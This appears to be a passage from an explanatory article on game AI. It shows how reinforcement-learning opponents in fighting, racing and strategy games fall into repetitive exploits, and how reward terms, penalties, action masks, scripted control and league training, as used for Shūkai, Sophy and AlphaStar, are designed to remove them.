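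Repetition, such as a fighter throwing forty identical kicks, could also reveal that an opponent is a machine. The PUBG players said they usually couldn't recognise bots during a match, and several had found them cleverer than they expected. Zhang and colleagues want to keep players from recognising Shūkai as a bot, and they designed its rewards partly to prevent actions that look illogical.

### The price of another training run

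If the fix for an exploit is a new reward or new training opponents, the studio has to train the agent again. For Shūkai, this means training a league of three agents together. Besides the 9,000 processor cores, Zhang and colleagues used 12 graphics processors (GPUs), and the ten rounds of training lasted 78 hours in all. One run therefore uses

12 × 78 = 936 GPU-hours

9,000 × 78 = 702,000 core-hours

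Zhang and colleagues don't give a price, so the table below uses simple, invented rates to compare the costs. The testing costs are based on an assumed two minutes per match including loading, 400 ninjas, and three difficulty levels for Shūkai.

| Item | Amount | Assumed rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 702,000 core-hours | $0.02 | $14,040 |
| GPUs | 936 GPU-hours | $0.50 | $468 |
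| A tester plays each ninja once at each level | 40 hours | $40 | $1,600 |
| Testers play every pairing of ninjas once | 5,333 hours | $40 | $213,320 |

Nearly all the computing cost comes from the ordinary processors that run the game, because the agent needs an enormous number of practice matches. One training run still costs far less than paying people to check all 160,000 pairings, and a single match per pairing might not reveal a bad habit. So testers have to check a sample of pairings, and they have to start again after each training run because retraining can change how the agent behaves in situations that were fine before.

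The delay from retraining may matter more than the cost. A 78-hour run takes more than three days, so a studio with this setup could fit only two into a week, which is how long Sony AI had to repair Gran Turismo Sophy before its 2021 race. If the first new reward produced another exploit, the studio would have time for only one more run.

Meanwhile, players keep encountering the fault. Spread evenly over two years, Shūkai's 500 million matches would average about 685,000 a day. If players used all the ninjas equally, an exploit that affected only one ninja in 400 would spoil about 1,700 matches a day.

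Zhang and colleagues give no figure for the players or money lost to an exploit, so a studio would have to estimate its own. Suppose a million players encounter the exploit and each is worth $5 in future sales. Retraining and a 40-hour check cost about $16,100 at the rates above, or the future sales from 3,220 players. The repair pays for itself if the exploit would otherwise drive away more than about 0.3% of the players who encounter it. This estimate leaves out the wages of the engineers who diagnose the fault, which could easily exceed the computing cost.

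### What held developers back in 2020

People who built learned agents often complained of slow training and constant checking before those agents had reached many players. For *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (2020), Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann interviewed 17 people who made game characters: seven from big-budget studios, four from independent studios and six from industrial research labs. The studio developers mostly used scripted methods. The complaints about reinforcement learning came largely from the lab researchers, who worked with commercial games but built demonstrations rather than finished products.

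One engineer's first agent needed millions of samples of play but could collect only five a second, so an experiment would have taken a couple of weeks. The big commercial games couldn't run faster, as the small games common in research can, because the computers couldn't keep up and the simulated physics broke down. Unfinished versions also had bugs, such as attacks that didn't work, and these often stopped training altogether.

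A designer described the work as setting a goal for the agent, training it, watching the result and adjusting the settings for another attempt. Each attempt took days at the time, and the designer could influence the agent only indirectly.

Three of the people who used reinforcement learning said that graphs of training results didn't reliably predict how an agent would behave. One had learned to distrust unusually high scores, because the agent might have found a way to collect reward without doing the task. Another preferred to ask whether the agent was fun to play against. Finding out meant playing against it or watching recordings, and one engineer called evaluating each new version tedious. A designer at a big studio warned that even large teams of professional testers might report unusual but desirable behaviour as a bug.

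Some studio developers had the simpler objection that the finished game had too little computing time to spare. One had three milliseconds to choose actions for 24 opponents on seven-year-old hardware, or an eighth of a millisecond for each. Another had rejected neural networks for this reason and used a hand-tuned scoring system instead.

Jacob and colleagues kept their group small so they could interview each person in depth, and they recruited participants through personal recommendations. Their results record the problems these people met but can't show how common each problem was across the industry. Since then, Tencent, Sony and EA have put learned agents into released games, so these problems no longer rule out a commercial release, at least for companies of that size.

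## Setting rewards and limits that remove exploits

A studio that wants to stop its fighter from kicking all match can change what earns the agent points, subtract points for unwanted behaviour, forbid certain actions, or let a script control part of the character. Rewards and penalties only influence what the agent learns, while prohibitions and scripts also apply in the released game, whatever the agent has learned.

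### What to reward

An agent rewarded only for health and victory can win with any move that works, so designers who want a particular kind of opponent add reward terms for it. Zhang and colleagues studied a large amount of human play in Naruto Mobile and found that people mostly fight in one of three ways, so they wrote a reward for each. The aggressive reward depends mostly on the opponent's remaining health and favours a quick win. The cautious reward prioritises the agent's own health and resources, such as the energy that a defensive substitution uses up. The balanced reward weighs both fighters' health and the available resources against each other. The paper gives no weights for the three styles.

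The rewards shifted the agents' behaviour in the intended direction. Zhang and colleagues collected more than 120,000 matches and scored the moves with a system based on experts' judgement. The cautious agent was more inclined than the aggressive one to open a fight by waiting and counter-attacking, and the balanced agent fell in between. The agents still generally fought more cautiously than people did and timed their defensive skills more precisely. These people were rated 1500 or more, so they were stronger than Shūkai's usual opponents, who are rated below 1300.

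*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) lists the reward weights for a similar set of styles. The agents fought three-minute duels in the online role-playing game Blade & Soul. Every agent earned 10 points for a win and lost 10 for a defeat, and health was also scored on a scale of 0 to 10. The styles differed in the penalty for each time step, the penalty for distance from the opponent, and the relative importance of the two fighters' health.

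| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty per time step | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Distance penalty | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Weight of own health to opponent's | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Average match length | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |
| Matches won against professionals | 11 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 10 |

The defensive agent had no time penalty, so it had little reason to finish a fight, and its matches lasted almost the maximum time the rules allow. Oh and colleagues use match length to measure how defensively an agent plays, and by that measure the reward worked. But in a released game, an opponent that runs down the clock in nearly every duel could easily count as a degenerate exploit.

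The aggressive agent's success against professionals isn't a clear reason to copy it either. The professionals explained that people often need a break between exchanges, and this agent never gave them one. Its time penalty was also large. With steps of a tenth of a second, the penalty would total 14.4 points over a full-length match before discounting, more than the 10 points for winning. If the penalty were much larger, losing quickly could score better than winning slowly.

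Style rewards make agents differ from one another, but each agent can still have a single narrow habit. In the kick example, the fighter deals an average of 7 points of damage per exchange and takes 1.2. Suppose that with varied play it deals 4.4 and takes 0.4, for the usual net of 4.0. Weighting the fighter's own health 6:4, as in Blade & Soul's defensive style, makes each point of damage taken count 1.5 times as much as a point dealt. The kick then scores 7 − 1.8 = 5.2 and varied play 4.4 − 0.6 = 3.8, so the defensive fighter still kicks. Varied play scores higher only if damage taken counts more than 3.25 times as much as damage dealt.

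### Rewarding special moves in Street Fighter II

Paying directly for a wider range of moves seems more promising. Wang and colleagues wanted their Street Fighter II agents to use special moves, which require a precise sequence of button presses. They paid one agent 10 points each time it triggered a special move, tripled its reward for the damage such moves caused, and charged it 1 point for each ordinary attack. (They then scaled all rewards down by the same factor, which leaves the proportions unchanged.)

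This agent used 156% more special moves per round than a baseline agent with a simpler network. However, an agent with Wang and colleagues' network and an ordinary health reward already used 64% more than the baseline. The ratio between the two results, 2.56 to 1.64, suggests that the new reward raised the use of special moves by about 56%.

It didn't produce the skilled play the designers wanted. Ordinary attacks also became more frequent during training, despite the penalty. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent was trying to trigger a special move by repeatedly pressing roughly the right buttons. Their agents also relied too much on special moves. After such a move, the character briefly can't act or defend, which an opponent with long-range attacks can take advantage of.

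The 10 points are the most questionable part of this reward, because the agent collects them even when the move misses. The triple reward for damage is safer, since a miss earns nothing. But an untrained agent rarely triggers a special move by accident, so it might never discover the triple reward. A designer could reward attempts early in training and phase out those points once the agent has learned the inputs.

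Wang and colleagues used the same reward terms to intentionally make a button-spamming agent for beginners. They set the value of health to zero, gave the agent 2 points for each ordinary attack and subtracted 3 for each special move.

### What to penalise

The most direct way to stop the fighter from repeating the kick is to penalize it for using the same move twice in a row. The kick is worth 5.8 points per exchange and varied play 4.0, so a penalty above 1.8 makes non-stop kicking worse than varied play.

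But the agent has another option. It can alternate the kick with a jab worth 3.8, which averages

(5.8 + 3.8) / 2 = 4.8

An agent that alternates kicks and jabs never repeats a move, so it never incurs the penalty, however large. Alternating beats non-stop kicking once the penalty exceeds 1, and it always beats varied play, so no penalty makes varied play the best of the three. The penalty therefore replaces one exploit with another, and the player faces alternating kicks and jabs until the match ends.

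A penalty measured over a longer window catches this pattern. Suppose the fighter loses 2 points whenever it uses a move already used at least three times in its last nine moves. The table compares this with a 2-point penalty for repeating the last move. It assumes that varied play spreads moves evenly enough to avoid both penalties, and that varied play still averages 4.0 when interrupted by an occasional kick.

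| Pattern | No penalty | Penalty for repeating the last move | Penalty over ten moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the kick | 5.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Kick and jab in turn | 4.8 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Varied play | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Three spaced kicks in ten, otherwise varied play | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

With the longer window, non-stop kicking and alternating both do worse than varied play. The agent does best with exactly three kicks in every ten moves, the most it can throw without a penalty, and the designer can change this 30% cap. With only the penalty for repeating the last move, the agent could average 4.9 by alternating the kick with different moves from varied play, so half its moves would still be kicks. The longer window still allows three kicks in a row, so a studio might use both penalties together.

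Such a penalty is meant to change which policy is best, so the guarantee that Ng, Harada and Russell proved for safe shaping rewards doesn't cover it, and the designer has to check for new loopholes. If the game has two nearly identical kicks, for example, the agent can avoid the penalty by switching between them unless they count as one move. Blocks may need an exemption, because a fighter should block repeatedly when a human kicks repeatedly. The agent also needs to observe its own recent moves. Otherwise, the same kick in the same apparent situation sometimes loses the agent 2 points and sometimes doesn't, and the network can't learn when the penalty applies. Wang and colleagues' network receives its own button presses from the last 100 steps, although they included these to help it learn special moves.

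### Walls and collisions in Gran Turismo

Penalties have also created new exploits in real games. An early Gran Turismo agent drove alone and earned reward for its progress around the track. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that when the researchers added a fixed penalty for touching a wall, the agent either ignored the penalty or avoided it by braking fully and standing still, depending on the penalty's size.

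The researchers replaced the fixed penalty with one that depends on the car's kinetic energy, which rises with the square of speed. Hitting a wall at 200 km/h therefore brings four times the penalty of hitting it at 100 km/h. A light touch at low speed brings only a small penalty, so the agent no longer has to avoid every risk. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) uses a similar penalty, the time spent touching a wall multiplied by the car's speed, to stop the agent from using walls to change direction quickly.

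Racing against other cars requires more reward terms. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) report that their agent, Gran Turismo Sophy, learned to follow a fast opponent when rewarded only for progress, because this earned plenty of reward without risking a crash. They therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground to them. Because the two are equal, the agent shouldn't profit from dropping back and overtaking the same car again.

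Fair contact was harder to reward, because the game's data show when two cars touch but not whether a steward would penalise anyone. Wurman and colleagues tried several formulas for penalising collisions according to the circumstances. Stewards and test drivers found that agents trained with formulas meant to assign blame more accurately were much too aggressive. The researchers don't explain why, but when a formula leaves some collisions unpenalised, an agent has an incentive to look for them.

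For the final races in October 2021, the team penalised every collision the agent was involved in, regardless of fault, and added extra penalties for contact that was probably unacceptable. Penalising every collision is unfair to an agent hit from behind, but it is much harder to exploit because the agent can't gain anything by shifting the blame.

To measure the effect, Wurman and colleagues trained new agents with parts of the collision penalties removed. A team of four agents of each version ran ten seven-lap races against four copies of the October agent. The researchers compared each team's score with its number of "questionable collisions", a rough indication of contact that might earn a penalty. Agents trained without the full penalties were notably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

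This experiment shows a trade-off between race results and contact, but not how many seconds clean driving adds to a lap. Under the cautious rule, the October agent was still fast enough to win. Its four cars scored 104 points over three races, while four of the world's best players scored 52. In a separate test without opponents, agents trained with a penalty for leaving the track were faster than those trained without it, averaging 114.47 seconds a lap instead of 115.07. They also stayed within the track limits on 98% of laps instead of 90%.

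Later research kept the combination of penalties. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the baseline Sophy agent's reward includes a complex penalty intended to determine fault and a separate penalty for any contact. It also includes one penalty for changing the steering angle and another for changing direction many times in a short period. These last two resemble the short and long penalties for the kick, but they discourage erratic steering rather than repetition.

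*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) shows why a fixed penalty for contact is useful alongside a variable one. The variable penalty is the square of the difference in speed between the two cars, so it almost disappears when they travel at nearly the same speed. An agent could then lean on the car beside it with almost no penalty. The fixed penalty applies even when the contact is gentle.

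For Gran Turismo 7, Sony AI (2025) says it trained Sophy to show "greater levels of sportsmanship, finesse, and temperament" and to be enjoyable for players of all abilities. The announcement includes no reward weights or collision counts, so it is evidence of Sony's goals for the agent but not of how much cleaner the driving became.

### What to forbid

An action mask can change the network's action scores before the program turns them into probabilities. In Blade & Soul, Oh and colleagues replace the score of every unavailable skill with negative infinity, so the skill's probability is exactly zero. The agent has 44 skills and the option of doing nothing, but typically only about eight skills are available at a time.

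That mask only enforces the game's own rules. Zhang and colleagues added further masks to Shūkai to make it a suitable opponent for people, but they don't list the forbidden actions. For the kicking fighter, a studio could forbid a fourth kick in any ten moves, which sets the same 30% limit as the longer penalty. But a penalty works only during training, so an agent with a frozen policy may break the limit when it meets an unfamiliar opponent. A mask also applies during play, so the agent stays within the limit even if the player falls for every kick.

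A mask can still shift an exploit to another action, just as a penalty can. Suppose the policy gives the kick 86%, the jab 10% and everything else 4%. If the mask forbids the kick, the remaining probabilities scale up, and the jab rises to about 71%. An agent that gets the mask only after training may therefore overuse the jab instead. If the mask is in place during training, the agent can learn what to do when the kick isn't available.

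Masks are also less flexible than penalties. Suppose the opponent has 10 points of health left and a fourth kick would end the match. The mask forces the fighter to do something else, which may look foolish. A penalty of 2 wouldn't prevent the winning kick, which would earn 70 points with Naruto Mobile's sevenfold reward on the last step. A designer can write an exception into the mask, but only for situations they have anticipated.

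### Slower reactions and dropped actions

Some exploits depend on reacting faster than any person can. A fighter that blocks every attack the moment it starts and then counter-attacks may score very well but be hopeless to play against. Oh and colleagues delayed their agents' decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds, which they describe as the average reaction time of professional Blade & Soul players. With that delay, an agent that makes ten decisions a second reacts a little over two decisions late, so it can't see and block an attack that lands sooner than that.

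Zhang and colleagues made Shūkai decide less often, also to match human reactions. They then created its three levels by varying its response delay and its execution probability, the chance that the game carries out an action the agent selects. They don't publish the values.

As a hypothetical example, if a level's execution probability is 60% and each action is independent, the agent completes a planned three-move combination only 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of the time. This makes the agent much easier to beat. But if it selects the kick 86% of the time, kicks still make up 86% of the actions it carries out.

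Slower decisions could even encourage repetition, as the one-second holds in Nguyen and colleagues' Street Fighter II experiments suggest. But holding movement choices can help agents learn. Oh and colleagues found that agents choosing a new movement every tenth of a second never progressed beyond random motion, while agents that held each choice for a second learned to approach and retreat. Those agents could still choose a new skill at every step. For a studio that only wants human reaction times, a delay therefore seems safer than long holds on attacks, because the agent still decides frequently but acts on slightly old information.

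### What to leave to scripted AI

A studio can avoid some exploits by not letting the network control the relevant behaviour. *Training Interactive Agent in Large FPS Game Map with Rule-enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent controlled partly by a network and partly by written rules. The agent plays Arena Breakout, a Tencent shooter in which people collect equipment and try to leave the map alive. It appears mainly in matches with highly skilled players and attacks the people it meets.

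The network controls when to fire and where to point the gun, but rules determine where the shots land. The rules select an aiming point from the visible parts of the opponent's body, then scatter the shots at random within a circle around that point. Each shot must also land within a circle a third as wide around the previous shot, which imitates a person controlling the gun's recoil in a short burst.

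With this arrangement, the network doesn't have to learn to handle recoil, and the agent can't develop perfect aim because training can't shrink the circle. The agent could still learn bad habits in the decisions that the network does make, such as firing continuously or waiting behind the same wall in every match.

Control of movement is divided differently. A standard program can find the best path to a target using the game's navigation mesh, a map of the surfaces on which characters can walk. If the agent always followed these paths, it would move just like a scripted character. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore let the network decide when to request a path. A mask then blocks the agent's other movement options until it reaches the target, meets an enemy or runs out of time. In a fight, the agent usually moves step by step in a direction the network chooses.

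This network, unlike Shūkai's, makes its choices in sequence, so each choice can mask later ones that conflict with it. For example, the game doesn't allow the agent to fire and move at the same time, so choosing one masks the other.

Scripts give designers more control but less variety. Jing-Wen Yang, who leads Tencent's intelligent-character team, said this in a conference talk reported in Inven Global's *Tencent Unveils Shooter AI Agent That Rejects Player Orders*. Rule-based systems are reliable and predictable but can't go beyond what their designers wrote, while reinforcement learning needs clear tasks and rewards. Aiming suits a rule, because designers know roughly how accurate they want an opponent to be. A fixed script works poorly for choosing attacks in a fighting game, because players learn it and then win the same way every time. ARC Raiders' designers write the robots' attacks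 themselves and accept that risk.

Limits on a learned agent can have the same drawback if they are too strict. Suppose the kicking fighter has ten moves and a mask forbids any move it has used in its last nine. After nine different moves, only one is still allowed, so the fighter must repeat all ten in the same order for the rest of the match. A player who notices the order can predict every attack. If the mask instead allows up to three uses of a move in every ten, the player can rule out a move only when the fighter has already used it three times.

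## Training against varied opponents

Training against varied opponents can remove even exploits that nobody has noticed, while penalties and masks only deal with those a designer has thought of. During training, an agent keeps using an exploit only while it earns more reward on average than the alternatives, and every opponent that punishes the exploit lowers that average.

The kicking fighter shows how much punishment it takes. The kick is worth 5.8 points per exchange against the script and −1.2 against an opponent that has learned to block it. If blockers make up a share b of the training matches, the average kick is worth

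5.8(1 − b) − 1.2b = 5.8 − 7b

If varied play is still worth 4.0 against everyone, the kick remains the better choice until b reaches about 26%. One blocker among ten equally common opponents isn't enough, because it brings b to only 10%. The studio needs an opponent that punishes the trick, and the fighter has to meet that opponent often; league training automates both.

### How a league works

DeepMind introduced league training in 2019 with AlphaStar, its StarCraft II agent. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al.) describes a league of stored policies and a few agents that are still learning.

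The main agent is the one the developers want to use, and it trains against the entire league. A main exploiter trains only against the current main agent and doesn't need to beat anyone else. If the main agent kicks too often, for example, the exploiter only needs to block and counter-attack. A league exploiter trains against all the stored policies and looks for weaknesses they share, such as a low sweep that none of them can block. DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws.

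Each learning agent periodically adds a frozen copy of itself to the league. Once the league contains a blocker, the main agent keeps losing when it uses the kick against that opponent, so training makes the kick less likely. The exploiter then returns to an earlier starting point and looks for another weakness. Because the old copies stay in the league, the main agent loses matches if it forgets how to handle an early trick. This helps prevent the circling seen in simple self-play.

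The main agent doesn't meet all the copies equally often. If it wins a share x of its matches against a stored opponent, its chance of meeting that opponent next is

f(x) / (the sum of f over all stored opponents)

Zhang and colleagues, who use the same method for Shūkai, give two choices for f. The first, (1 − x)^p, favours the opponents that beat the agent most often, and does so more strongly as p increases. The second, x(1 − x), favours opponents about as strong as the agent.

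Suppose the fighter wins 90% of its matches against each of the nine opponents in the league that fail to block the kick, and 20% against the one that blocks it.

| Weighting | Matches against the blocker | Average value of the kick |
|---|---|---|
| All opponents equally | 10% | 5.1 |
| x(1 − x) | 16% | 4.6 |
| 1 − x | 47% | 2.5 |
| (1 − x)² | 88% | −0.3 |

Only the last two weightings make the kick earn less than the 4.0 that varied play earns. Once the fighter learns to beat the blocker, the two meet less often, and the kick may again earn more than varied play. But if the fighter returns to the kick, it starts losing to the blocker, and the blocker's share of training rises again. Squaring is also risky, because a fighter that spends 88% of its training on one opponent could develop a new narrow habit against it.

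Vinyals and colleagues tested these parts separately in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. An agent that played all its earlier versions equally often reached an Elo rating of 1143. Weighting those versions by win rate raised the rating to 1273, and playing half the matches against its current self raised it to 1540. Pure self-play reached 1519, but that agent won on average only 46% of its matches against its most difficult past version, while agents trained with the other methods won about 70%. Adding main exploiters to the setup that produced the 1540 rating raised it to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824.

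The full league had twelve learning agents and produced almost 900 stored policies in 44 days. The main exploiters did worse as training went on, while the main agents did better against separate test opponents that followed particular human strategies. Both trends suggest that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left. AlphaStar also outranked 99.8% of human players online, but it played anonymously. Vinyals and colleagues point out that its ranking doesn't directly measure how well it would resist people who played it repeatedly to find flaws, as customers of a commercial game can.

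### Shūkai's league

AlphaStar's agents all had the same type of network. Zhang and colleagues thought such agents might explore the same strategies, so they built Shūkai's league from networks that receive different information. Some of the game's data identify things, such as which ninja is fighting or which skill it just used. The rest are numbers, such as health, waiting times and the position of a hurt box.

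| Network | Own ninja | Opponent | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full identity | Identity and numbers | Identity and numbers | League exploiter |
| Partial identity | Identity and numbers | Numbers only | Main agent and main exploiter in the version chosen for release |
| No identity | Numbers only | Numbers only | Alternative main agent and main exploiter |

Each agent trains for ten rounds. A round ends when the agent wins more than 80% of its matches or runs out of time, and a copy then joins the league. The main agent always continues from where it stopped. The main exploiter resets every round, and the league exploiter resets with a probability of 25%, though never in its first three rounds. AlphaStar's exploiters could return to a network trained on human matches, but Zhang and colleagues lacked good enough human data for that. A reset in Shūkai's league therefore seems to return the agent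 to one of its last three versions, chosen at random.

Training three agents over ten rounds leaves about 30 stored copies, a far smaller league than AlphaStar's. The league also uses only 50 of the game's more than 400 ninjas, which reduces the possible pairings from 160,000 to 2,500. The selection favors popular ninjas and takes 15 from each of the two strongest ranks and 10 from each of the two weakest. The training program gives more matches to the stronger ninjas, but spreads a fixed share of matches evenly over all pairings. This produced a stronger agent than random or uniform selection did. But it also gives the agent less practice with weak ninjas, so an odd habit may be more likely to survive in matches with them.

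Zhang and colleagues tested the finished agents in sets of 2,500 matches against an "oracle", an agent that had trained for longer and could use information normally hidden from players. With familiar opponents, the full-identity network was the strongest main agent and the no-identity network was the weakest. With ninjas from outside the 50, the full-identity network lost 36% of its competence, measured by Elo, while the other two stayed about as strong. The partial-identity network was the best compromise, so Tencent released it.

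A network that receives its opponent's identity as input can learn a separate trick for each ninja, and the trick may be useless against a ninja it hasn't trained against. Without that input, the network has to rely on information that means the same thing for every ninja, such as where the hurt box is. This probably makes some narrow habits less likely, but the tests measured strength rather than repetition, so a fighter that beat the oracle with the same kick every time would have scored well.

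After 70 hours with the same resources, the mixed league's partial-identity agent was also 22% more competent than the agent from a league of identical networks. In the paper's abstract, this appears as a 22% improvement in sample efficiency, which would normally mean needing less practice to reach the same level. A percentage gain in Elo rating is also hard to interpret, because the scale has no natural zero. A 22% rise would mean winning about 78% of matches against the old version if the rating started at 1000, but about 93% if it started at 2000.

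In further tests, most of the benefit came from the league exploiter. A league exploiter with the same network as the main agent improved competence by around 20%, and one with full identity information improved it more. Adding matches against the current version of the main agent made little difference, although it had helped AlphaStar considerably.

### Three styles in Blade & Soul

In an older and simpler system, Oh and colleagues trained aggressive, balanced and defensive Blade & Soul agents against a shared pool of opponents, to which each agent regularly added copies of itself. Early in training, 80% of matches were against recent copies, and this share gradually fell to 10% so that the agents wouldn't forget how to beat older ones. The system had no exploiters and didn't weight opponents by win rate.

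To test whether sharing helped, Oh and colleagues trained a second set of agents, each with a pool containing only its own style. Agents from both sets then played opponents they hadn't met in training, which used the other two styles. The agents trained with the shared pool won 73.6% of these matches on average, and those trained with separate pools won 64.4%.

Training against varied opponents helped the defensive agent, whose win rate rose from 56.5% to 75.3%, but the aggressive agent's win rate hardly changed, at 64.7% and 64.8%. Oh and colleagues explain that an opponent under constant attack has to fight back, whatever its usual style, so the aggressive agent had much the same experience with either pool. An agent with a dominant habit could have the same problem, because it mostly sees how opponents respond to that habit.

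In 2018, the three agents together won 62% of their matches against professional players, and the aggressive agent had a much higher win rate than the other two. The result was impressive for its time, but every match used the same character class, out of 11 in the game, so it is evidence of strength in one type of duel rather than of varied play.

### Rewarding agents for being different

Instead of designing the styles by hand, developers can reward agents for differing from one another. Halina and Guzdial (2022), in *Diversity-based Deep Reinforcement Learning Towards Multidimensional Difficulty for Fighting Game AI*, did this with three agents in FightingICE, a fighting game built for research. A separate network, the discriminator, receives a situation and an action and estimates which agent chose the action. Each agent's reward is

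ln D − ln(1/3)

where D is the probability that the discriminator assigns to that agent. If the discriminator can only guess, D is one third and the reward is zero. A D of 0.9 earns about 1.0, and a D of 0.05 costs about 1.9.

Winning didn't matter in this phase, which took about 48 hours on one desktop computer. Halina and Guzdial then trained each agent further with a reward for winning and a penalty for losing, using smaller updates to preserve its style. In both phases, the agents fought an opponent that chose its actions at random.

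The three agents chose different actions in 84% to 99% of 10,000 randomly generated situations. They also won 60 of 90 matches against three agents with hand-written rewards for aggressive, balanced and counter-attacking play. Those opponents had all settled on much the same plan, an uppercut followed by projectiles.

However, one of the new agents, Sweeper, used a low sweeping kick in almost every situation. It won 24 of its 30 matches against the agents with hand-written rewards, the best record of the three. The discriminator rewards an agent for being easy to recognise, and an agent can easily achieve this by relying on one move that the others rarely use. Halina and Guzdial's method therefore made the agents differ from each other without ensuring that each agent varied its own play.

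Sweeper lost all ten of its matches against Combo, the agent with the widest range of moves, so its habit was beatable. It would make a tedious opponent for players, though Halina and Guzdial didn't test their agents with people. It could still be useful in a league, since a main agent that met it often would have to learn to defend against low kicks. Fuchs and colleagues enforce variety by training hockey agents one after another and giving no reward for strategies similar to those already found.

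### Starting against people

A few early matches against human opponents may not prevent an exploit. In *Making the boss smarter*, Erdész and Troll (2025) trained two versions of the final boss in a roguelike, a game in which the player fights through rooms of randomly generated enemies. Agent A trained only by self-play, while Agent B trained against people for the first 30,000 of its roughly 500,000 steps and then switched to self-play. In self-play, each agent fought its last ten saved versions, with half the matches against the newest. Both agents earned a reward for varying their attacks.

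Ten semi-professional players tried both bosses and answered a questionnaire.

| | Agent A (self-play only) | Agent B (people first) |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment, out of 5 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Frustration, out of 5 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Unpredictability, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Preferred as the final boss | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Most players thought Agent B had the better strategies (the paper gives both 70% and 90%). But six of the ten complained that it overused its "black hole", an ability that holds the player in place. Erdész and Troll suspect that the agent found a loophole in the reward. The problem wasn't visible in the training graphs, where both agents' entropy settled between 1.7 and 1.8 and Agent B had the higher Elo rating. The higher rating is weak evidence that Agent B was stronger, because each agent was rated against its own earlier versions.

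The study used only one training run per method and ten testers, too few to establish that starting against people causes such habits, but it does show that early human opponents don't guarantee varied play. AlphaStar's results suggest that keeping some human influence throughout training matters more. Its network first learned to imitate human matches, which alone gave it an Elo rating of 936 in the simplified setting. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rating to only 1020, but also penalizing the network throughout training for departing from the human-like policy raised it to 1400. This method needs many recorded matches, which a studio won't have for an unreleased game.

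### Faster exploiters for a changing game

A league is hard to use during development because the game may change every day, and an exploiter's discoveries can be out of date before training ends. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Exploiter*, a paper by researchers from Ubisoft and McGill University, try to speed up the search. Their exploiter uses the main agent's own estimates of how well it is doing:

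exploiter's reward = reward from the game − αγ × (main agent's highest estimate of its future reward)

Here α is a weight between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. The second part applies at every step except the last. If a kick leaves the main agent in a position it rates as bad, the exploiter benefits immediately instead of at the end of the match. To prevent reward loops, the researchers shift the second part down so that it never adds points.

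The main agent's estimates can be wrong, so α has to be small. In the board game Connect 4, an agent that relied entirely on its opponent's estimates failed to learn, but one with α set to 0.01 learned much faster than an ordinary agent. In Atari Boxing, the method helped when the only other reward came at the end of the match, though a simple reward for every punch landed worked better.

Bairamian and colleagues also ran a complete league in a test version of Ubisoft's fighting game For Honor, and report that their method outperformed strong alternatives. A studio should still run some ordinary exploiters, because the main agent's estimates are likely to be least accurate in positions it has rarely encountered, and those positions may contain undiscovered exploits.

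### What a league can miss

A league can't train an agent out of a trick that no member can beat, and adding members doesn't necessarily add new strategies. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a Tencent paper, describes a smaller version of AlphaStar's league, with one main agent and four exploiters. The agents kept improving, but the variety of strategies across the league remained significantly limited. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters found weaknesses much better when each had a specific goal. Simply enlarging the population is less promising, since *DiffFP* notes that it takes more computing and brings diminishing returns.

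A league tends to fill with strong players, so an agent trained in one may also meet too few beginners. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trained against its own past versions and a fixed set of hand-written weak players that imitated common human types. A fighting game could also use imitation beginners, but they might bring the exploit back. If 80% of training matches were against beginners who never block, the kick would be worth at least 4.4 points on average and would again beat varied play. A studio that adds weak opponents should therefore limit their share of the matches or also penalize repetition.

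Recent research outside commercial games gives mixed support for training against varied opponents. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), six agents share a resource while an exploiter tries to take too much of it. Agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters had exploitability scores of 1.20 to 1.51, where lower is better. Agents trained against one fixed adversary scored 1.90 to 2.24, and a group with no protection scored 6. But in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), which used a cooperative task, rotating varied teammates during training brought no significant benefit. Teammates have no reason to punish a bad habit as an opponent would, so the second result is weak evidence about fighting games.

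In the Street Fighter II experiments of Li and colleagues, even league training left weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiments, reports a 94% win rate for a new exploiter against the league-trained agent. An agent without weaknesses would hold the exploiter to 50%.

An exploiter can train against a frozen agent for far longer than any one person would play it, so this is a severe test. But a released agent faces many players, and a trick that one of them finds can spread to the rest within days.

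## Checking an agent's behaviour before release

Suppose the kicking fighter finishes training with a 90% win rate against each of nine test opponents and 20% against a tenth, which blocks the kick. Its average is

(9 × 90% + 20%) / 10 = 83%

A high win rate can't rule out an exploit, because an exploit that wins matches raises the win rate. A studio that requires only an 80% win rate would release a fighter that reaches it through an exploit. It would reject a fighter that plays a varied game and wins 75% of its matches against all ten opponents, though most people would probably rather fight the varied one.

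EA's learned goalkeeper for EA SPORTS FC 25 is a milder example. According to *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, it saved 73.5% of shots in an automated test, while the game's scripted goalkeeper saved 65.6%. But it did slightly worse in a suite of tests that experts had written, completing 91.5% of them, while the scripted goalkeeper completed 94%.

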